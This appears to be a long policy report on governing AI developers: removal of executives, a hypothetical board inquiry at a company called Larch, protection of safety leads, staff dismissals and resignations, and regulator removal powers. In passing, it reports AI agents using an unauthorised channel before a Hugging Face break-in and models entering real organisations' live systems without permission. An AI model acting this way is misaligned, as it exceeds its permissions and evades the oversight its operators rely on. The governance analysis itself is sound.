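The Upper Tribunal gave Staley a complete rehearing before a panel that the FCA, his accuser, had not chosen, which private executives rarely get. It heard the case over twelve days in March and April 2025 and published a decision of more than 90 pages. The FCA had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, and either side could use evidence that the FCA had not seen when it made its decision.

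In the letter at issue, sent in October 2019, Barclays stated that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before" he joined the bank in 2015. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and the two were in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment.

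The FCA accused Staley of recklessness, not of taking part in Epstein's crimes or knowing of them. The tribunal therefore had to decide whether he knew the letter was inaccurate and whether he saw a risk that it would mislead the regulator. Staley conceded that if he saw the risk, it was unreasonable to take it. The judges agreed to read the letter in its context, as he had asked, and still found that he knew it contained inaccuracies that might mislead. They also found that he had not told Barclays everything.

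The tribunal could set the fine itself, and reduced it because he would never receive the lapsed shares that the FCA had counted as income. It had less power over the ban. It could only dismiss his challenge, if the ban was a reasonable decision on the facts the tribunal had found, or send the matter back to the FCA to reconsider.

This division seems to lead the Upper Tribunal to uphold bans but reduce fines. In *Richard Brian Fenech and Heather Imogen Dunne v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), it upheld two bans and reduced both penalties. Mishcon de Reya noted in a 2025 review that the tribunal had cut the penalty in every recent case the FCA won. The FCA does not always win at the tribunal, which told it to reconsider its 2021 decision to ban Markos Markou, chief executive of a mortgage broker. The Court of Appeal then found that the ban was right, and by July 2025 the Supreme Court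 had refused to hear his appeal, according to the FCA.

The British procedure is thorough but very slow. The FCA opened its investigation in December 2019, and Staley remained chief executive until the autumn of 2021, when the FCA sent him its preliminary conclusions. His ban took effect on 23 July 2025, almost six years after the letter. An AI developer would release several generations of models in that time.

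### American appeals and board-appointed reviews

A removal order from an American bank regulator takes effect 30 days after it is served, without waiting for court review. The banker has the same 30 days to ask a federal appeals court to overturn it, but the appeal does not pause the order unless the court says so. A banker who consented to the order cannot appeal. The appeals judges review the agency's record and findings and do not rehear witnesses.

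A banned American banker stays out of the industry during the appeal, while a British one can continue to hold senior posts if a firm will appoint them. The American approach suits a danger that grows with time, while the British rehearing better protects against a regulator that decides too early. A law for AI developers could combine a quick suspension, which a judge could lift within days, with a full rehearing before any lasting ban. NIS2's temporary ban, which ends when the company fixes the problem, is already close to such a suspension.

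When a private board removes a chief executive, the usual substitute for an appeal is a review by an outside law firm. These reviews can be thorough, but the board chooses the lawyers, sets their questions and decides what to publish. A dismissed chief executive who returns may have helped choose the directors who commission the review, as happened at OpenAI. The review is fairer if the board names the firm and publishes the firm's instructions before the work starts, and if the directors who commission it neither voted for the dismissal nor owe their seats to its reversal. A company with a small board may have no such directors, in which case it could ask a retired judge, chosen jointly with the executive, to decide the disputed facts.

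### Ten days at Larch

Suppose Larch is a listed company and plans to release a model on a Monday. A week earlier, an engineer sends an outside director a log showing that the model failed a safety test of whether it could help a novice make a known pathogen. The chief executive had given the board a paper reporting that the model passed. The chair, who is also Larch's president, had approved the paper, so he withdraws and the outside directors take over.

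Besides the evidence, they have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone with the right access could copy the weights in an afternoon, and anyone with a copy can run the model without Larch's safeguards.

| Day | People and evidence | The model and its weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | Directors hire outside lawyers, who copy the test logs and every draft of the board paper | The lawyers preserve the record of who has copied the weights |
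| 2 | An engineer from another team compares the log with the paper; directors show the evidence to a possible interim chief executive | The head of security lists who can copy weights, release models or switch off safeguards |
| 3 | Directors suspend the chief executive on full pay until day 10, give her the allegation and documents, appoint the interim and make a short announcement | Directors halt the release; security staff close her accounts and require two people to approve any copying of weights |
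| 4–5 | Lawyers interview the safety lead and the people who drafted the paper | Safety staff run the failed test again |
| 6–7 (weekend) | The chief executive replies in writing, and the lawyers check the records she names | Security staff review all copying since day 1 |
| 8 | She answers the directors' questions with her own lawyer present | Directors receive the new test result |
| 9 | Lawyers deliver findings of fact; last day to file Form 8-K | No change |
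| 10 | Directors restore her, dismiss her or extend the suspension once, and publish their reasons | The halt continues until the model passes |

The directors wait until day 3 to halt the release because an earlier order would warn the chief executive before they had checked the log. If the release were due on day 2, they would have to halt it on day 1, even though this would warn the chief executive.

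Closing the chief executive's accounts is easier than ending her authority over staff. She may never have had personal access to the weights, and her power comes mainly from people following her instructions. The directors must therefore tell the security, release and infrastructure teams in writing to stop following them. They must also tell the company that rents Larch its computers, and send it a copy of the board's resolution, because its staff may still list her as their contact. Staff who monitor models already in use should keep their access, since locking everyone out may create a worse danger than the one the board is investigating. Two-person approval would leave a record, though it would not stop two determined loyalists.

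Ten days are enough only because the question is narrow. The lawyers are investigating whether she knew the test had failed when she gave the board the paper, not whether she is generally honest. She may answer that the safety lead had told her the failure came from a faulty test set-up. If the lawyers find his message and the model passes on the second run, the directors should reinstate her and tell her she should have mentioned the failure. If they find the message but the model fails again, she was careless at worst, and the directors must decide whether they still trust her. If the lawyers find that she gave an instruction to leave the result out until after the launch, the directors have cause to dismiss her.

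If she resigns on day 4, Larch's directors should still finish their inquiry, because other people may have known about the result and the engineer who reported it deserves an answer. American bank law also lets the regulator act after a person has resigned.

The main risk, which worried OpenAI's directors in 2023, is that a suspended chief executive could spend a week persuading staff and investors to demand her return. The directors can tell her not to discuss the case with employees, but they can't stop employees from discussing it with each other. They can explain the suspension on day 3 in words they won't have to take back, by saying that a test record and a board paper disagree, that outside lawyers are finding out why, and that the directors will decide by a named date. Staff who dislike the suspension then have a reason to wait a week before threatening to leave.

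The suspension should lapse on day 10 unless the directors vote otherwise, because an open-ended suspension could become a removal that nobody has to justify. This makes the final vote important. Published accounts of OpenAI's two-thirds rule mention only dismissal. If an ordinary majority can suspend the chief executive, five of the nine directors could start this timetable and find that he had hidden the result. They would still be one vote short of the six needed to dismiss him.

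## Protecting the safety lead from removal

The ten-day inquiry at Larch began when an engineer sent a log to a director. Normally the warning would come from the safety lead, whose job includes telling the chief executive that a model is not ready. The main worry with a safety lead is that the chief executive can remove someone who would have told the directors the truth, whereas with a chief executive it is that directors cannot remove someone who misleads them.

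### How other fields protect people whose job is to object

Banks, derivatives firms, airlines and government departments also employ people to object, and lawmakers have tried several ways of protecting them.

| Post | Who must agree to the removal | Must the remover give reasons? | Who outside must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of risk at an EU bank | The board, in its supervisory role | No | Nobody, under this rule |
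| Compliance chief at a US dealer in security-based swaps | A majority of the board | No | Nobody, under this rule |
| Compliance chief at a US swap data repository (2011 rule) | A majority of the board | No | The regulator, within two business days |
| Data protection officer in the EU | Nobody | No, but dismissal for doing the job is unlawful | Nobody, under this rule |
| Director of safety at a US airline | Nobody | No | The aviation regulator, within ten days |
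| Inspector general of a US federal department | Nobody besides the President | Yes, in detail | Congress, 30 days beforehand |

The banking rule is meant for cases like Paul Moore's. The British bank HBOS dismissed Moore, its head of regulatory risk, in 2004. In 2009, after HBOS had needed a rescue, he told a parliamentary committee that he had lost his job for warning that the bank was growing too fast. James Crosby, the chief executive who dismissed him, denied this, and HBOS cited a report by its auditor, KPMG, that had rejected Moore's claims.

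Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive bars a bank from removing its head of risk without the approval of the board in its supervisory role. The head of risk must also have direct access to the board. The European Banking Authority has explained that the risk function must be able to warn the board independently of senior management. Amendments that member states had to apply from January 2026 added requirements for other "key function holders", according to Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024).

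Direct access may protect the head of risk more than the vote does, because directors who regularly speak to that person in private can judge the chief executive's complaints about them. Neither access nor the vote helps if the directors share the chief executive's appetite for risk. At the American broker MF Global, the chief risk officer, Michael Roseman, objected to the firm's growing bet on European government bonds. The directors knew of his objections but approved larger positions. The firm replaced him in early 2011 and collapsed that October.

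American derivatives rules differ in who can remove a compliance chief. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires a majority of the board to approve the compliance chief's removal and pay. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's rule for futures brokers and swap dealers, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), gives these powers to the board or the "senior officer", who is normally the chief executive, so it does not protect the compliance chief from the chief executive.

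The futures regulator was stricter with swap data repositories, which store records of trades. Its 2011 rule required a board vote to remove the compliance chief and notice to the regulator within two business days. The regulator learns from the notice only that the post has a new holder, but can quickly call the departed compliance chief and ask what happened.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids employers to dismiss or penalise data protection officers for performing their tasks. The German engineering group Leistritz dismissed its officer in 2018, saying it was restructuring and would use an outside provider. German law is stricter and allows dismissal only for serious cause, and the lower German courts held that restructuring did not qualify. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries may give this extra protection, provided it does not prevent the dismissal of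 an officer who is unqualified or failing at the job. Under the GDPR alone, the Leistritz officer would have needed evidence that the restructuring was a pretext.

US airlines may replace their director of safety without anyone's consent, but must tell the Federal Aviation Administration within ten days of a replacement or vacancy. A similar rule for AI developers would have required OpenAI to report that it had no permanent head of preparedness at the end of 2025.

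Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside US government departments, have the most elaborate protection of the six, and it has failed the most publicly. Since 2008 the President has had to give Congress reasons 30 days before removing one. In 2020 President Trump told Congress that he had lost confidence in two of them, Michael Atkinson and Steve Linick, and put both on leave during the notice period, which immediately ended their powers. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons" for removal and advance notice of such leave.

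On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without the 30 days' notice the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give notice and remove them again after 30 days.

A company would be easier to hold to such a rule than a president. Its bylaws could provide that a removal without notice has no effect, and the safety lead's contract could make such a removal expensive. But even with a better remedy, the inspectors general could still have been removed, because their law only delays a president who is determined to remove them.

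### Dismissals at Google and OpenAI

Employers and safety staff often disagree about whether a departure was a dismissal. Timnit Gebru was co-lead of Google's ethical AI team in December 2020, when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions for staying and said she would otherwise arrange to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, while Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work. Two months later Google dismissed the other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

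In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on superalignment, the attempt to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document on preparedness that he had shared with outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also said that he had angered the company by sending the board a memo about OpenAI's weak security. OpenAI denied that the memo had led to his dismissal.

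The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the autumn of 2026 followed a similar pattern, though they were researchers rather than heads of teams. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, describes OpenAI's search for the source of a press story about the design of its Astra model. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages in some of their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

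Before that, Balesni had been circulating a proposal that developers not adopt designs that hide a model's written reasoning from people. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak had argued inside the company that METR, the outside group examining the Hugging Face break-in, would not get enough access. Greenblatt denied being the source of any leak to the press.

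On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company's investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" published by the three fired researchers, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

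Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. On 11 September Korbak wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The company had evidently tolerated open criticism for weeks. Disappearing messages also destroy the record that would settle the dispute, although Korbak called them ordinary security practice. However, OpenAI has published no evidence, and a company that wanted to get rid of its critics would be unlikely to give criticism as the reason.

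Google and OpenAI cited the handling of information in all these dismissals except Gebru's. Safety staff are unusually exposed to that charge because they often have to explain a company's models to outside evaluators. A rule against dismissing people for raising concerns would not settle such a case. Korbak wants written rules on how staff may deal with auditors. These would also help the company, which could then point to the rule that someone had broken.

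### Resignations

Most of the senior safety staff who left OpenAI resigned. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team together, left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time and accused it of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half the staff working on long-term risks had left. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, also resigned in late 2025.

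More leaders left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company less than a year. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left in the same period. One person told Axios that the wider run of departures was a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, but did not say whether that included the safety staff.

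OpenAI has described Heidecke's departure as part of a useful change. In a memo to staff, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". He told Wired that under Mia Glaese the safety teams would have an "earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Earlier involvement may help, because a safety team that sees a model only in its last week has little time to change it. But Glaese is also responsible for research, and Heidecke may have left because the reorganisation had shrunk his post, or for reasons of his own.

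David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the beginning of October. He explained in an essay in The Atlantic that he left because he thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. OpenAI responded that it was working with more outside evaluators and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

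Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left in September, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives".

### Reassignments and disbanded teams

A company can also end a safety lead's role while keeping the person on staff, as OpenAI did when it moved Madry and later Candela out of preparedness work. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team when Sutskever and Leike left, and in October 2024 it disbanded a team that studied the world's readiness for advanced AI. In February 2026 it disbanded the mission alignment team and made Achiam chief futurist. According to Gizmodo, he resigned about five months later.

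Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI had filled the preparedness post by July 2026 and kept it separate when it put the safety teams under Glaese. The disputed report that the company had disbanded the preparedness team came a month later. If that report was correct, the post may have remained after losing most of its staff.

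A developer may have innocent reasons for disbanding its safety team, since AI developers reorganise constantly and disband product and research teams too. Safety staff might also have more influence working among the people who build models than in a separate team. But spreading them out leaves nobody whose main job is to compare warnings from different teams, such as the two sightings of the agents' unauthorised channel before the Hugging Face break-in.

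### What the developers' own rules provide

Anthropic's safety framework has given its safety lead more authority than OpenAI's framework has. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced by version 3.0, committed the company to keeping a responsible scaling officer, who decided with the chief executive whether a model and its safeguards met the policy and received staff reports of possible breaches. The policy did not specify who appointed or removed the officer, or on what grounds.

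In practice, the protection came from who held the post. Jared Kaplan, who took it in October 2024, is one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, so he has a say in how they vote their special share. A chief executive would find it awkward to dismiss him for giving unwelcome advice. A hired successor would lack that standing. However, a co-founder also has a large personal stake in the company's success.

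OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not say who appoints the head of preparedness or what is required to remove that person. Staff can report suspected breaches under a separate policy on raising concerns. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI must follow under Californian law, does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If OpenAI came to rely on the newer document, the group could lose much of its work even if all its members kept their positions.

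The company has not published any rule requiring the Safety and Security Committee to approve the removal of a safety lead. It could add one without changing its structure, and doing so would also settle whether the committee's right to approve safety matters covers dismissals.

### What SB 53 and other whistleblower rules cover

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about AI risk, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They had little legal protection because most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and few laws applied to AI.

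California's SB 53 partly closes the gap. It protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include almost any safety lead. The developer may not punish them for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors each quarter.

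An employee who shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal wins unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Even so, SB 53 would probably not have protected Balesni for his chats with Greenblatt, because an outside researcher is not an authority or a manager. Nor would it have covered Korbak's dealings with METR. To be protected, they would need to show that OpenAI was actually punishing them for concerns they had raised inside the company, and that those concerns were serious enough to qualify.

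For the same reason, the law protects little of a safety lead's ordinary work. Most of that work is telling managers that a test is incomplete or a safeguard needs two more weeks, and such warnings rarely disclose a specific danger of mass death. A chief executive who tired of them could replace the lead before the lead had made a protected report. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, has the same limit because it protects reports of breaches. Both laws also offer a remedy only after the removal, through a lawsuit or a complaint.

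On 29 October 2026 twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to dismiss OpenAI staff for sharing safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The letter has no legal force. If its account is right, the two employees warned the right people and were overruled, which no whistleblower law would have prevented.

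### The argument for protected tenure

The argument for protecting the safety lead from removal depends on four assumptions: that the lead must sometimes oppose the chief executive, that fear of removal makes some leads hold back, that directors cannot easily get the same advice elsewhere, and that a rule on removal would do more good than harm.

Few people dispute that a safety lead must sometimes oppose the chief executive. The two can agree, as they apparently did when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a lead who always agreed would add nothing to their decisions.

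The evidence that fear makes safety leads hold back is mostly indirect. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns, but he is a party to the dispute. Experienced safety researchers can also find another job within days, so they fear dismissal less than a bank's compliance chief in a small town would. But a dismissed lead loses access to the models and any influence over them, which people who took the job out of worry about AI may value more than the salary. The record of public criticism is also a biased sample, because it leaves out those who kept quiet.

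Outside evaluators could eventually give directors a second source of advice. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR's staff "employee-like access", though it told employees not to share its model designs with METR. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood and redacted some of the findings METR could share. The internal safety teams promised under the White House accord might also help, but the companies will appoint them. For now, directors who want to know what a model did in testing still depend mainly on the safety lead.

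A rule on removal is much less certain to make a difference. The rows below test the simplest such rule, which requires directors to approve a safety lead's dismissal, against the cases at OpenAI.

| What happened | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|
| Leike resigned in 2024 over the company's priorities | No |
| OpenAI moved Madry and Candela out of preparedness work | Only if it covered reassignment |
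| OpenAI disbanded the mission alignment team in 2026 and gave its head a new title | Only if it covered abolishing the post |
| Heidecke resigned in 2026 after a reorganisation | Only if it covered changes to the reporting line |
| OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Only if it covered staff below the lead |
| Robinson resigned over the pace of releases | No |

The simple rule would not have applied to any of them. Its supporters can answer that a protected lead would have argued harder and might have had less reason to resign. That is possible, but Leike and Robinson complained that they could not change the company's course, rather than about the threat of dismissal. A useful protection would therefore have to cover more than dismissal, which strengthens the objections to it.

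### Entrenchment, poor performance and removal in substance

A safety lead whom nobody could remove might block releases out of excessive caution or self-importance. This risk depends on the lead's powers. OpenAI's heads of preparedness and safety systems cannot block a release, so protecting them would entrench advisers. An officer who must agree to each release, as Anthropic's had to under its 2025 policy, could hold up the whole company. For such an officer, a fixed term of perhaps three years, renewable by the independent directors, would be safer than permanent tenure.

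German-style protection, which allows removal only for serious cause, is probably too strong for either post. A safety lead can do the job badly without misconduct, for example by running tests so slowly that the results arrive after the decision they were meant to inform. Requiring independent directors to approve the removal handles such cases better than listing the faults that justify it. The chief executive would show the directors the late reports, the lead would explain the delay, and the directors would decide. Part-time directors may struggle to judge a technical dispute, but they could ask an outside evaluator whether the tests were sound.

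The chief executive should not be able to suspend the lead while the directors decide. Otherwise the lead could lose their powers immediately, as the two inspectors general did under Trump in 2020, on the first day of the notice period. If the chief executive has evidence of something urgent, such as a lead copying model weights, the directors can meet that evening.

Taking away a safety lead's staff and access is harder to prevent than dismissal. Suppose Larch's safety lead has 40 staff and objects to a release in March. In April the chief executive moves 30 of them to the research teams, citing better coordination, and in May a new security policy ends the lead's access to unreleased models. The lead still has the title, the salary and full protection from dismissal. The GDPR partly addresses this problem for data protection officers, since employers must give them the resources and access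 their work requires, and they report to the highest level of management.

Larch's directors could adopt a similar duty by requiring notice before any large cut in the safety lead's staff, computing power or access, or any change in whom the lead reports to. They should not have to approve every reorganisation, since some will be sensible and the company may make several a year. After each notice, the lead would meet the directors without the chief executive. The directors would probably notice if a change was proposed a month after the lead had raised an objection.

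Protecting the safety lead from removal also makes the choice of lead more important. A chief executive who expects to be unable to remove a safety lead for three years has a strong incentive to pick an agreeable one, and the rule would then protect that person from directors who wanted someone tougher. The independent directors should therefore also approve the appointment, and should be able to remove the lead without the chief executive's consent.

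These protections do not help a lead who resigns, as most have. The simplest remedy is for the independent directors to interview every departing safety lead in private, and for the company to promise that no confidentiality or severance agreement will limit what the lead tells them. The directors would hear some grievances and self-justification, but a lead with no job left to protect might also tell them about a warning that managers had overruled. OpenAI has not said whether its Safety and Security Committee spoke to Heidecke or Robinson before they left.

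## Whether a regulator should have power to remove the leaders of an AI developer

An AI developer's directors can keep a chief executive who hid a failed test, even after the safety lead reports it to them. No American official has a power designed for that situation. Supporters of such a power worry about the people a dangerous model could hurt, while opponents worry about how officials would use the power.

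### The argument

The case for letting a regulator remove the head of an AI developer has five premises:

1. A serious failure at an AI developer would mostly hurt people outside the company.
2. Its directors and owners cannot remove a dangerous leader in time, or will not.
3. Fines deter the leaders of such rich companies too little.
4. A regulator could judge whether a leader is fit for the post.
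5. Officials would use the power fairly.

Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because a power to stop the dangerous model might protect outsiders just as well without removing the leader. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no milder power would protect them as well.

### Who wants AI leaders to answer personally

Most of the recent proposals would expose leaders to lawsuits or prosecution rather than let a regulator dismiss them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). It would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it failed to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack. Murphy said the bill would force the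 heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time" (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, wants "liability or criminal sanction" for anyone whose AI does illegal things (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026).

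Some investors agree, including Giorgos Tsetis (2026), who co-founded a food supplement company and has invested in Anthropic and xAI. The law held him personally responsible for the safety of his supplements, and he says this changed how he ran the business: "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list". He would punish only leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, deny their safety teams resources or ignore them, or hide problems.

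The closest proposal to a removal power comes from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing. In 2024 it called for a public register of people in high-stakes technology roles, including company leaders in critical infrastructure, from which unethical people could be struck off as doctors can be (ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors*). It also wanted chartered status to become a licence to practise in fields such as AI, according to UKAuthority. Under these proposals, being struck off would amount to disqualification by a professional body.

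Opponents mostly object to regulation in general. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said lawmakers must "not smother American innovation" or the country would lose the race to China. President Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes the reverse of Tsetis's remedy. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers who volunteered, and certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

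The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, compares AI executives to drunk drivers and calls criminal liability the simplest remedy. But he questions whether oversight by someone like Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, would be better than no regulation.

### Harm to outsiders, and boards that act too late

It is easy to show that outsiders would bear the harm. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had entered the live systems of real organisations without permission, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

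Chemical plants and cars also hurt bystanders, and governments mostly regulate the plant or the car and let victims sue. But an AI developer that helped cause an epidemic could never pay for the damage, so the threat of lawsuits is a weak safeguard against the worst outcomes. This is a good reason for strict regulation in general, but not specifically for a power to remove leaders.

The claim that boards act too late also has good support. Musk and Zuckerberg cannot be outvoted, and three directors can keep Altman in his post. Boards also face financial pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Directors who have approved spending on that scale need the revenue from new models to pay for it.

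The same paper contains the best objection to this premise, although it is about who can stop an AI system, not who can dismiss a chief executive. It argues that a developer can slow itself down but cannot slow the others, and that the problem comes from how companies, investors and countries interact. If so, a new chief executive would face the same rivals and bills, and would probably release the model too.

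Competitive pressure is a good reason not to remove a chief executive for moving fast. It is a much weaker reason to keep one who hides test results or defies an order to stop, because competition may tempt people to do these things but doesn't force them to. The slowness of boards therefore supports letting a regulator remove leaders only for dishonesty or for defying orders.

### Fines on very rich companies

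Tsetis calls corporate fines "just another line item". *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building uncontrollable AI, similarly predicts that lawsuits would take years and probably end in fines that are "inconsequential to these companies". California's SB 53 supports this view, since it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

Higher fines are an alternative to removing a developer's leaders. Anthropic itself has proposed civil penalties tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations (Quartz (2026)). A House bill would charge up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Anthropic's sales in May 2026 were running at $47 billion a year, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), or about $129 million a day, so the maximum penalty would take roughly 16% of its revenue. A chief executive who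 expected a model to win the market might still pay it for a month.

Larger fines would also fall on shareholders, while the executive who made the decision may profit from it. Tsetis notes that an executive who misleads investors about revenue can be personally liable, but one who makes a reckless decision about safety faces no such risk. This is a sound argument for some personal sanction, but it does not show that a regulator should have the power to remove executives, since a prosecutor can charge them without gaining any say in who runs the company.

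### Does personal accountability change conduct?

The argument about fines assumes that leaders behave better when they must answer for their own decisions. Most of the evidence on this comes from Britain's rules for senior bankers, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime.

The main study is the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority. The authority surveyed a balanced sample of 140 banks and insurers, interviewed practitioners and reviewed its own data. Of those who responded, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had brought positive and meaningful changes in behaviour. About 70% of the authority's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

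These figures are weaker than they look, as the authority acknowledged. A regulated firm has a reason to tell its regulator that the rules are working. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the sample covered less than a tenth of about 1,500 regulated institutions, though a balanced sample of that size can be informative if people answer candidly. The more serious problem is that the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how British banks would have behaved without the regime, especially as other post-crisis rules, including those on bonuses, were pushing in the same direction.

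The evaluation also cites a survey run by the Banking Standards Board rather than the regulator. It asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason than managers to overstate the regime's benefits, but the group surveyed widened over those years, so part of the rise may reflect the change in respondents.

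Records of what firms did are less encouraging. In about four and a half years, firms reported 16 cases of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules. With about 7,850 senior posts, that is roughly one case a year for every 2,200 posts. The authority itself called the number modest. Managers may have behaved well, or firms may have been reluctant to report them. The authority also found no clear evidence that the regime had led to larger or more frequent pay cuts after failures.

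Interviews give a more mixed picture. In a study summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2024), some people in the industry saw more careful decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk to protect themselves. Early signs also suggested that the rules might discourage good candidates. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were avoiding senior posts or playing down their importance when the rules took effect in 2016.

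Australia introduced a similar regime for bank executives in 2018. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews of accountable executives and the people who reported to them at 15 organisations. They found that executives felt more accountable. Including the people who reported to executives makes this better evidence than asking executives alone, but it still measures what people said, not whether fewer things went wrong.

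The studies suggest that personal accountability probably leads senior people to pay more attention and keep better records. That would be useful at an AI developer, where directors and investigators often cannot establish who knew about a warning. Some of the caution that bankers complain about might also be welcome in someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model. But the studies do not show that personal accountability prevents disasters, and none separates the effect of a power to remove people from the effects of written responsibilities, approvals and conduct rules. An AI law could gain much of the benefit without a removal power by requiring a named person for each safety decision.

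### Could a regulator judge fitness?

A regulator would need to know a company well before deciding whether to remove its leaders. A 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment argues that a law on advanced AI should regulate large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. A regulator enforcing such a law would routinely examine how a developer is run, so it would not have to rely on newspaper reports to judge the developer's leaders.

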